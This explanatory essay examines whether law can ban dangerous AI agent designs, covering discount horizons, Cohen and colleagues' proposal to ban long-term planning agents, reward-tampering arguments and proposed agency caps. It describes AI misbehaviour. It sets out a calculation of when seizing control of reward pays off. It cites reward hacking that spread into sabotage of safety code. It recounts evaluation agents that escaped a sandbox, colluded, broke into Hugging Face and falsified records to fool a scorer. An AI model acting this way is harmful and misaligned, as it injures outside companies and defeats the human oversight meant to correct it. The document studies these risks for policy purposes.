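# Can the law ban dangerous AI agent designs instead of setting capability limits?

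## What an agent design is, and what a law can regulate

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, using what it observes along the way. A program that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests, finds two of them failing and tries again is an agent in this sense, while one that answers a single question and stops is not. Coding agents of this kind are now ordinary products. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2*, its announcement of a model released in November 2026, that the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, further runs of a model that each take one part of the job.

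Laws that restrict powerful AI usually do so by setting a threshold. A capability threshold covers systems that can do a specified thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. A compute threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, covers systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is used as a stand-in for ability. Some researchers and legislators want the law to prohibit certain agent designs instead. An agent's design consists of what its developer trained it on and for, how it selects actions, and what memory and tools surround it. The main target is agents trained to maximise a numerical score over long periods. Michael Cohen and co-authors argued in 2024 that such agents, once capable enough, would gain most by seizing control of the score.

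Legislatures have banned or required designs before, in laws on machine guns, nerve agents, modified crops and nuclear reactors. In each case the drafters had to define the design in words that a court or an inspector could apply, that would still fit when the technology changed, and that manufacturers could not easily evade. For AI agents, that definition starts with the parts an agent is made of.

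### Reward and horizon

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, separate software returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody has to show the system the right action. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For coding agents, the reward can come from automatic tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an existing model on 1,700 programming tasks and set the reward to the fraction of target checks that its finished work passed. The reward fell to zero if the new code broke anything that had worked before.

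Since rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, the developer needs a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. The standard rule, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent. With γ at 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent.

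A system's horizon is how far ahead its training or settings take consequences into account. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. Consequences beyond the horizon still carry some weight, and other measures of the horizon are just as defensible. Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) also uses the number of steps after which only half of the total weight remains. By that measure, the horizons for the same two values of γ are about 69 and 693 steps.

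Changing the discount factor γ alone can change what an agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right path gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². The right path is worth more only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives little weight to the later 50, and a very far-sighted agent goes left because it counts the loss that follows almost in full. The example is simple, but it shows that behaviour need not shift steadily in one direction as the horizon grows.

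An inspector who knew only γ could learn very little about an agent's horizon, partly because γ applies per step and the developer decides what counts as a step. A planning program that works in months covers ten years in 120 steps, while a coding agent that issues a command every ten seconds takes 8,640 steps in a day. The coding agent has by far the longer horizon in steps, even though the planner looks much further ahead in time. Where every task has a definite end, the developer can also set γ to exactly 1, which leaves later rewards undiscounted. The expression 1/(1 − γ) is then undefined, and the horizon is the length of the task.

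### How developers build agents in 2026

Most current agents start as language models, programs trained to predict the next fragment of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the fullest public account of the rest of the process. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including transcripts of agents at work. Reinforcement learning followed in five areas, including search and the use of tools. In each area, the model acted in an environment such as a sealed-off computer or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the training algorithm made successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five resulting specialist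 models by combining their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and finished with training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days that followed the first two stages.

So "trained on reward" is a less precise category than it sounds. The K2 model was trained to imitate agents before it was trained on reward, and its last stage of training was imitation again. Most of the computation went into ordinary text prediction.

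The large commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning, pre-training and alignment among the research areas behind the model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers everything after pretraining in one sentence about "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning".

A trained model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and sub-tasks. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train other models, lists the usual tools, which read and write files, run commands, search files and the web, and manage what the model has in its context during a long session. Some scaffolds come from the model's developer. Others, such as the open-source OpenCode, work with models from several companies.

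Researchers disagree about what gives this assembly agency and whether agency comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, attribute agency to the scaffold. They argue that a huge model that only generates single answers has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to change a database has a great deal. They reject a sliding scale of autonomy and treat the move from a single answer to a loop as a change of structure. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 67 deployed agents, treat agency as a matter of degree. They note that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, and look for a combination of four properties: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, it behaves as if it had an objective,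 and it makes and carries out long plans.

Osmond and Jego's test is easier for an inspector to apply, since a loop is either in the code or absent. But it leaves out too much, because some of what makes an agent effective stays with the model when the surrounding software changes. When Mehta and colleagues changed only the weights of their coding model, the agent improved even in scaffolds that had not been used in its training.

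### What a rule can attach to

A statute on AI has to base its rules on some fact about a system or its use, and at least seven kinds of fact could serve. The list separates training from the rest of an agent's design because an inspector would need different evidence for each.

| The rule attaches to | Meaning | What an inspector would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What the system can do | Results of tests, for example in hacking or biology |
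| Training compute | How much computation the training used | Chip numbers, running times and electricity records |
| Design of the finished system | How it selects actions, and with what memory and tools | The scaffold's source code, the model files and any search program |
| Training process | What the developer trained it on and for | Training logs, data, the code that computes reward, and saved intermediate versions |
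| Autonomy in use | How much it does without a person's approval | Permissions, approval settings and records of its actions |
| Purpose | What the supplier offers it for | Contracts, manuals and advertising |
| Harm done | What damage followed | Incident reports, losses and the chain of events |

Some of this evidence is easier to get than the rest. A scaffold is ordinary code, which a competent programmer can read. A file of weights is a list of numbers with no record of how they were produced, so a rule about training depends heavily on the developer's own records. Those records can be very detailed. The K2 Team released 380 saved versions of its models, logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data, but it did so by choice. Outsiders do not always think to collect this information either. For every agent in their index, Casper and colleagues filled in a card of 33 fields,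 covering such things as the underlying model, memory, tools, intended uses and shutdown procedures, but no field records what reward, if any, the developer used in training.

Capability can also be hard to measure. Anthropic tests whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and as a precaution it treats its recent models as if they do. It also had to run several tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals lowered the scores. A design rule therefore does not have to be perfectly clear to be a workable alternative to a capability threshold.

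Whatever fact a rule is based on, its wording will only roughly match the danger. One definition illustrates the main kinds of mismatch. According to Osmond and Jego, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents. This technical description has no legal force, but suppose a statute banned agentic AI in that sense.

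The statute would be over-inclusive, meaning that it would ban harmless products, such as a travel service in which one sub-agent looks up trains and another looks up hotels. It would also be under-inclusive, meaning that it would miss dangerous products, such as a single agent with access to a bank's payment system. A developer could design around the statute, which means changing a product so that it falls outside the legal definition but still does the same thing. The developer would only have to give all the sub-agents' jobs to one agent that did them in turn. A customer could then buy that lawful agent and add a few lines of code that let it start and direct copies of itself. Turning a permitted product into a prohibited one by a small change like this is called conversion.

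Conversion can also involve further training. Mehta and colleagues started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with openly available weights, and improved it by reinforcement learning alone, without a new scaffold. A rule that applied to training would have to specify who is responsible for that later stage.

### Five test systems

A definition of a dangerous agent design is easier to assess by applying it to particular machines. The five examples below differ in whether they learned from reward, how far ahead they plan, and what they can do in the world.

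1. **The chess engine.** It learned by playing millions of games against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Before each move it searches through possible continuations of the game. Its only action is to name a move, and nothing after the end of the game affects its reward.

2. **The chatbot.** It began as a text predictor. People then compared pairs of its answers, the developer trained a second model to predict their choices, and those predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Users ask it for single answers. It has no tools and keeps no memory from one user to the next.

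3. **The coding agent.** It also began as a text predictor, and its developer then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that each take about a day, with reward at the end for the tests that the finished code passes. It runs in a scaffold that lets it execute commands, search the web, keep notes between sessions and hand work to subagents.

4. **The search-driven predictor.** Its abilities are similar to those of the coding agent, and it has the same tools and memory. Its developer trained the model only to predict text, including records of programmers and agents at work, and never on reward. A search program around the model collects several possible next actions from it, obtains the model's prediction of where each would lead, scores those predictions against the user's goal and carries out the action with the best score.

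5. **The logistics optimiser.** A freight company uses it to decide where to build warehouses, when to replace lorries and which routes to run, so as to minimise total cost over ten years. It works by solving equations that engineers wrote by hand, and no part of it learned from text or from reward. Every month it recomputes the whole plan from new prices and orders, and the company's managers put the next month's part into effect.

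## The 2024 proposal to ban capable long-term planning agents

In April 2024, five computer scientists and legal scholars, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in the journal *Science* that governments ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an agent would have a strong incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that safety tests would probably fail to reveal this.

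### What the proposal would prohibit

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, quoted the definition of a long-term planning agent in a September 2024 interview with Michael Cohen. Such an agent is an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

This definition doesn't refer to reward or learning, so it covers a hand-written program that compares plans by their expected long-run results. The word "algorithm" can cover a search program wrapped around a model as well as the model itself. Cohen treats long-horizon reinforcement learning as only an example, though the central one in current research. The definition gives no figure for "long".

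Cohen thinks some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build those and avoid the dangerous ones. Cohen would therefore relax the ban if researchers found a way to show that a particular agent was safe.

The proposal's three main measures would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, place strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and impose a reporting duty on developers. Cohen and colleagues pair reporting with controls on production to prevent unlawful development. Reporting matters more here than it would under a pure capability threshold, because an inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how the developer trained it.

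"Sufficiently capable" means able to escape human control and take over infrastructure. A regulator could not wait to observe that ability, since by then the developer would already have built the prohibited agent. In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggests that the regulator list the abilities that would let an agent escape, estimate the resources and training needed to produce them, and prohibit long-term planning agents above that level. One possible measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Cohen calls it crude and guesses at a limit of ten to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something.

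The ban combines a design rule with a capability threshold, using training resources to estimate capability. A program that plans ten years ahead on an office computer would be lawful. So would a system trained with enormous computation purely to imitate people, because Cohen would give such imitators "a pass". The design clause mainly exempts some systems above the compute limit and has no effect below it. The ban therefore has the known weaknesses of using compute to estimate ability.

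Cohen exempts imitators on the grounds that their output stays near the human level. A system that predicts what an essay writer will type may perform calculations far beyond the writer's ability, but it still produces an ordinary essay. Cohen accepts that someone might gain access to this hidden ability by retraining a strong imitator towards another objective, possibly with little effort. That would be a conversion, so the safety of the exemption depends on the controls on further training. Scientist AI, a non-agentic design that Bengio has since proposed, is also meant to stay outside the banned class.

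### Why an agent might take control of its own reward

The case for singling out this class draws on an argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Their example is a box with a screen that shows how well things are going in the world as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads.

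During training, two explanations fit everything the agent has observed. Reward may depend on the number on the screen or on the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test which is correct by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward goes up to 1, the camera explanation is correct, and the best plan from then on is to keep the card there.

The conclusion follows only under certain assumptions, which Cohen set out for the Center for AI Policy:

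- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how the world works.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the reward channel could bring high reward.
- Experimenting with that channel is not extremely expensive.
- Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control.

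The assumption about not ruling out interference is the easiest to dispute. Cohen grants that it is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose. Cohen adds that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. So the argument may fail for at least one kind of capable learner.

A card in front of a camera is harmless in itself, but people would take it away. An agent that maximises reward over a long period gains by stopping them, and then by making any other interruption less likely. The probability of an interruption never reaches zero, and the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy. In Cohen's argument, this is how a faulty reward signal leads to human extinction as a side effect.

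An agent's planning horizon and ability both affect whether it can expect to gain by seizing control of its reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and would receive 1 per step if it controlled the reward. An attempt to seize control takes 500 steps, during which the agent receives nothing, and failure leads to permanent shutdown. With discount factor γ and probability of success p, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), while the attempt is worth p × γ⁵⁰⁰/(1 − γ). The attempt is worth more only if p × γ⁵⁰⁰ is greater than 0.6.

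| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | γ⁵⁰⁰ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.007 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.61 | About 99 per cent |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.95 | About 63 per cent |

The agent with the shortest horizon never tries to seize control, however likely it is to succeed, while the one with the longest horizon tries as soon as its chances are moderately good. But the safe horizon depends on how quickly an agent could seize control. If a more capable agent needed only 50 steps, it would make the attempt even with γ at 0.99, once its chance of success rose above about 99.2 per cent. If a statute set a number for "long", legislators would have to lower it as agents improved.

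Cohen has also proposed a design that deliberately uses a short horizon. The agent works in a sealed room with a human user and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. Anything it did to the outside world would come too late to affect that reward. Cohen thinks developers could build such a system, but it would suit few businesses because it could not interact quickly with the outside economy.

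Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from reward to long-term goals in general. An agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch the agent off. This is why their definition leaves out reward, and it also answers part of the main objection to the proposal.

### Why the authors distrust safety tests

Governments usually deal with a risky product by requiring tests before sale. Cohen and colleagues reject this for capable long-term planning agents because a test would be either dangerous or uninformative. To find out whether an agent would escape if it could, a tester has to give it a chance to escape. The agent may escape if the chance is real, but if it recognises that the chance is fake, it can behave well in order to pass, and the result won't show whether it would take a real one.

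In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen considers whether testers could trick the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen expects this to work until some agent recognizes the simulation, and then to fail at once. Testers would get no warning from years of published successes with weaker agents, because none of those agents could tell they were in a test.

The argument is stronger against passed tests than against failed ones. A developer learns something important when an agent tries to break out of a simulation, even if an agent that stays put reveals nothing. Tests could therefore still justify stopping a project, but not approving one. The argument also applies only to behavioural evidence. Other evidence, such as a proof about the training method or a reliable way to read a model's internal workings, could in principle replace a behavioural test, and Cohen's willingness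 to relax the ban depends on something like that becoming available.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

The best-known objection is to the first step of the argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that reward only strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, so the system doesn't have to represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

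Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a plan to do so. On this view, Cohen's argument treats a fact about the training algorithm, that it selects for high reward, as a fact about what the trained system is trying to achieve.

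Cohen's reply is that, in a complicated world, an agent that works out what earns reward and acts on it should score higher than an agent with a set of fixed habits. Training that selects strongly enough for high scores, across varied enough tasks, should therefore favour the first kind of agent. Whether real training does this is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether an agent ever happens to find a successful way to cheat while training is still adjusting it.

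Turner's objection is also weak against designs that calculate the expected score each time they act. A chess engine that searches ahead for winning positions pursues wins because its programmers wrote the search that way. The objection doesn't remove the danger from an agent that has learned some other long-term goal either, since that agent would also be better able to achieve its goal if nobody could stop it. Researchers still disagree about whether training on reward reliably produces long-term goals of any kind.

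Evidence on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, is relevant to the proposal. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including one in which it sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the researchers repeated the training with instructions that described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

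Both versions of the model earned reward for the same cheats but learned different things from it. This supports Turner's view that reward alone does not determine what a system will pursue. But it should reassure regulators little, because ordinary training on reward produced a model whose cheating spread to other behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters as its answer. In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' usual refusals and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure their full ability.

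Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

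The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026). But OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

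Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automatic scorer, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task, but they had inferred from a published paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave an interest in the scorer among their reasons, and 89 gave an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

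This resembles the example of the camera and the card. The agents targeted the process that awarded the score, and many had no honest way to earn it, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the benchmark were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Cohen and colleagues had warned about this situation, in which an agent built to maximise reward finds the reward withheld. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, but very few held back for that reason.

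Other findings fit the theory less well. ExploitGym was a test, so the agents were not about to receive a reward for passing, and their goal of passing presumably came from training. A simple maximiser of its own score would also not give up that score to help others. Yet according to Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, progress on the shared projects often depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Some of these agents already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. Even so, the pattern looks more like a mixture of learned tendencies, including persistence, cooperation and a strong drive to pass, than like the single-minded agent of the 2022 argument. One agent even vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into granting access.

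Outside experts disagreed about whether to call the behaviour "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for conduct so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies malicious goals. Both spoke before the investigators had published anything about motives.

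To ban a design, lawmakers most need to know which feature of the agents caused this behaviour, and the investigation could not determine that. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model, and OpenAI removed some details of that model's training from their report. Long-horizon training may have been the cause, but so may sheer ability, the impossible tasks or earlier training in teamwork. METR had called for independent investigations of root causes shortly before this narrower one began, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

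The incident is more relevant to testing. A test of dangerous abilities harmed an outside company, as Cohen's argument would lead one to expect. The test was also highly informative, because the agents made little effort to hide from human investigators. They falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the work records that the investigators examined, but they did this to deceive a scorer they imagined. They also misjudged how the test worked. Agents at this level therefore reason a great deal about how they will be assessed and still get it wrong, so useful tests are still possible today. Cotra warns that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better, and is not sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late.

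### Applying the definition to the five test systems

The definition sorts the five test systems differently from a rule about reinforcement learning.

| Test system | Does it compare plans by expected results? | Horizon | Long-term planning agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, by search | One game | Only if a game counts as long |
| Chatbot | No | One answer | No |
| Coding agent | Not openly, but training favours actions that lead to success | About a day | Probably, if a day counts as long |
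| Search-driven predictor | Yes, by search | As far ahead as its predictions reach | Yes, if they reach far enough |
| Logistics optimiser | Yes, by solving equations | Ten years | Yes |

The logistics optimiser fits the class most clearly and is the least alarming of the five systems. It was built to prefer plans that lower costs over ten years, and an inspector could confirm this from the code in an afternoon. It is legal only because the ban also has a capability test, which it doesn't meet. The chess engine is in a similar position, although a limit based on computation alone could cover an engine that had played enough games against itself. To exempt such an engine, a regulator would have to add that outputting chess moves gives a system no way to escape control.

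The chatbot learned from reward, so Cohen would call it a reinforcement learner in the technical sense, but it still falls outside the definition. If a user asks for a ten-year business plan, the chatbot produces the kind of text that people rated highly, and its training did not depend on whether such a plan worked.

The definition handles the search-driven predictor better than a ban on reinforcement learning would, because the developer never used reward but the search program does what the definition describes. It is harder to find someone to hold responsible. The model alone is a pure imitator and would qualify for Cohen's exemption, but a customer who adds the search program, perhaps with a few hundred lines of code, turns it into a prohibited agent. The ban could address this only through its controls on resources, by treating the powerful but lawful model as an ingredient of a prohibited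 agent.

The last of the five, the coding agent, is the closest to the products that companies now sell. No part of its code compares plans. Any planning it does happens inside the weights, because of training that rewarded finished work at the end of a day.

### Does "designed to" cover planning that emerges from training?

On a narrow reading, a system is designed to plan only if its developer intended it to plan. Cohen's comments to the Center for AI Policy give this reading some support, since they describe the target as systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". The developer of the coding agent could argue that it intended to produce working software and that any long-term planning was a by-product. If a court accepted this argument, the ban would not cover most modern agents.

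A broader reading would look at what the training selects for. If reward comes only at the end of a long task, training favours whatever leads to success at that point, and the developer could reasonably be said to have designed the system to act for long-term results. This reading would be easier to apply because a court could examine the reward code and the length of the tasks, without having to decide what goals the trained agent has, the question that divides Cohen and Turner.

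The broadest reading would cover any system that plans well over long periods, however it learned to. This would make the rule a test of ability and leave the words "designed to" with no effect. It would cover an agent that was trained on one-hour tasks but turned out to be competent at month-long ones. It would also cover a text predictor that learned to plan from human examples, a kind of system Cohen wants to exempt.

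The middle reading is the most workable, but a developer could evade it. The developer could divide a month-long project into one-hour episodes, give no weight to anything after each hour, and have a second model score the project at the end of each episode by how likely it is to succeed eventually. Every setting an inspector could read would show a one-hour horizon, yet the agent would learn to work towards a goal a month away. To close this gap, the statute would have to count the period covered by the prediction behind each reward, as well as the period over which the agent collects rewards.

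Whether the class includes most leading models of 2026 depends on whether training counts as design and on how long "long" is, which the proposal doesn't specify. In 2024, Cohen described language models as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", whose strength came from imitating text. That description is harder to defend now that Anthropic advertises a model that works for days on loosely specified projects and OpenAI writes of "an era of long horizon models". Some of the agents in the July incident had budgets that let them run for several days. If days are long enough and training counts as design, most leading models probably qualify, although their developers publish too little about task lengths and rewards for an outsider to be sure. If "long" means years, perhaps none do. If a legislature chose days, the design clause would exempt almost none of the leading models, and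 the ban would work much like the compute threshold it was supposed to improve on.

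## Proposals to measure agency and cap it, and non-agentic designs

The 2024 proposal would ban planning over a "long" period but does not define "long". Several researchers have since suggested measuring how much agency a system has and setting a legal maximum. They disagree about whether to measure the number of actions an agent takes between human checks, patterns of activity inside the model, or settings in the scaffold's code. Other researchers want to build powerful systems with little or no agency, which would stay lawful under such a limit. How well either idea would work depends on how hard it is to add agency to a system that lacks it.

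### Limiting how many actions an agent takes alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami argues that limits on training compute are inadequate because an agent that searches through many plans before acting gets much of its ability from computation done while it works. A limit on this computation would be hard to apply, because agents can store the results of one search and reuse them in another. Actions are easier to observe, and the developer decides which ones an agent can take.

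Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its risk of causing a global catastrophe is low, and strongly acceptable if that risk is very low. Under the proposal, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If sequences of T actions also prove strongly acceptable over a period of use, the limit can rise to T + 1.

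The formal version gives every sequence a danger score, which nobody can observe directly. A sequence is acceptable if its score is at most 0, and strongly acceptable if its score is at most −ε, where ε is a safety margin. Osogami assumes that two sequences' scores never differ by more than the distance between the sequences, so any sequence within distance ε of a strongly acceptable one is acceptable. In the simplest version, the distance is the difference in length and ε is 1. A regulator could also measure distance by content, in which case a long but familiar task might need no new approval while a short, novel one would.

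Suppose regulators know that every sequence of 100 actions scores at most −1. A sequence of 101 actions is at distance 1 from one of these, so it scores at most 0 and is acceptable. For 102 actions, the same reasoning only guarantees a score of at most 1, which may be unacceptable. To raise the limit to 102, regulators need new evidence that sequences of 101 actions also score at most −1, and they need similar evidence for each further increase.

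That evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose that each action in a run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident. The risk per run is then 1 in 10,000 for 100 actions, 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 actions and about 1 in 100 for 10,000 actions. Raising the limit by one action adds almost no risk, but raising it step by step from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the risk about a hundredfold. Regulators who compared each limit only with the one before would not notice the increase, because it would take billions of runs to tell the risk of 1,001 actions from the risk of 1,000. They would have to require every new limit to meet the same fixed ceiling on risk, as the formal version does with −ε. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an accident. For a ceiling of 1 in a billion, which would be more suitable for human extinction, it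 takes about 3 billion.

Risk can also jump when an agent is allowed more steps. An agent that needs 500 steps to seize control of its reward cannot succeed in 499, so a perfect record at 499 steps would not show whether it is safe at 500. Osogami's assumption about similar sequences rules out such jumps, and the paper accepts that only empirical study can show whether its assumptions hold. A good record is also weak evidence about an agent that waits to cause harm. Osogami mentions one that acts harmlessly until a set date that falls after its deployment.

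An agent limited to 100 actions could still take 1,000 if it ran ten times and left itself notes. Osogami would count linked actions together, including those of agents that pass work to one another, but has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. Counting each agent's actions separately would have understated what the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do together.

The count also depends on what the developer lists as one action, since a single command can start a script that performs thousands of operations. Osogami answers that an agent isn't fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most coding agents now on sale, regardless of the count, because they can run any program they write.

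### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure agency in the language model that drives an agent. They divide it into three parts:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person.
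- **Goal persistence** is how doggedly it pursues a goal after setbacks, by changing its strategy and keeping the goal.

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate some property from them. Yida Chen and others had already used probes to read a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and to alter that picture. Boddy and Joseph propose to do the same for the three parts of agency. At chosen layers, software would replace the activations h with

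h + αv

where v is a direction associated with, say, persistence, and α sets how hard to push. A second probe would read the result, and the software would adjust α until the reading matched a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could set different maximum readings for different industries, along with a ceiling that no developer could exceed. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

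Boddy and Joseph present control through probes as a hypothesis and write that it needs empirical validation. They do not test it, so their paper can't show whether persistence corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations, or whether a reading of 0.5 means the same thing in two different models. The automatic adjustment could also correct the reading without changing behaviour much, because the software changes the activations only until the reading is right.

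Even an accurate probe of the model would miss the source of some agents' persistence, which is the scaffold. For example, a scaffold could restart the model every time the tests fail and stop only when they pass. The agent would then keep working until the tests passed, even though the model may stop early on each run. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also delete the lines of software that add αv, so a legal ceiling would be easier to enforce on models that run only on their developers' own computers.

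### Scoring the scaffold

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score the scaffold instead. They tried their method on ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They read each application's code without running it, and scored it low, middle or high on five attributes.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
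| Actions | Conversation only | Fixed tools for particular actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computation | A container that protects the host computer | Open access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum |
| Human involvement | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
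| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

An inspector could apply much of this by looking up settings. In AutoGen, for example, one setting determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about stopping, or never asks. Eight of the ten applications scored high on actions. Seven scored high on human involvement, meaning their agents never had to consult anyone.

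Three researchers scored the applications independently. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.30 for actions, the attribute most directly connected with harm, partly because developers add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. A company could reasonably contest a legal limit based on scores that vary this much between trained raters.

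Developers could also easily comply with such a limit without serving its purpose. An AutoGen agent that "always" asks for human input can continue after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. Its human involvement would earn it a low autonomy score even when nobody was watching it. To prevent this, a statute would have to require that a person actually answer, and an inspector would then need records of use as well as code.

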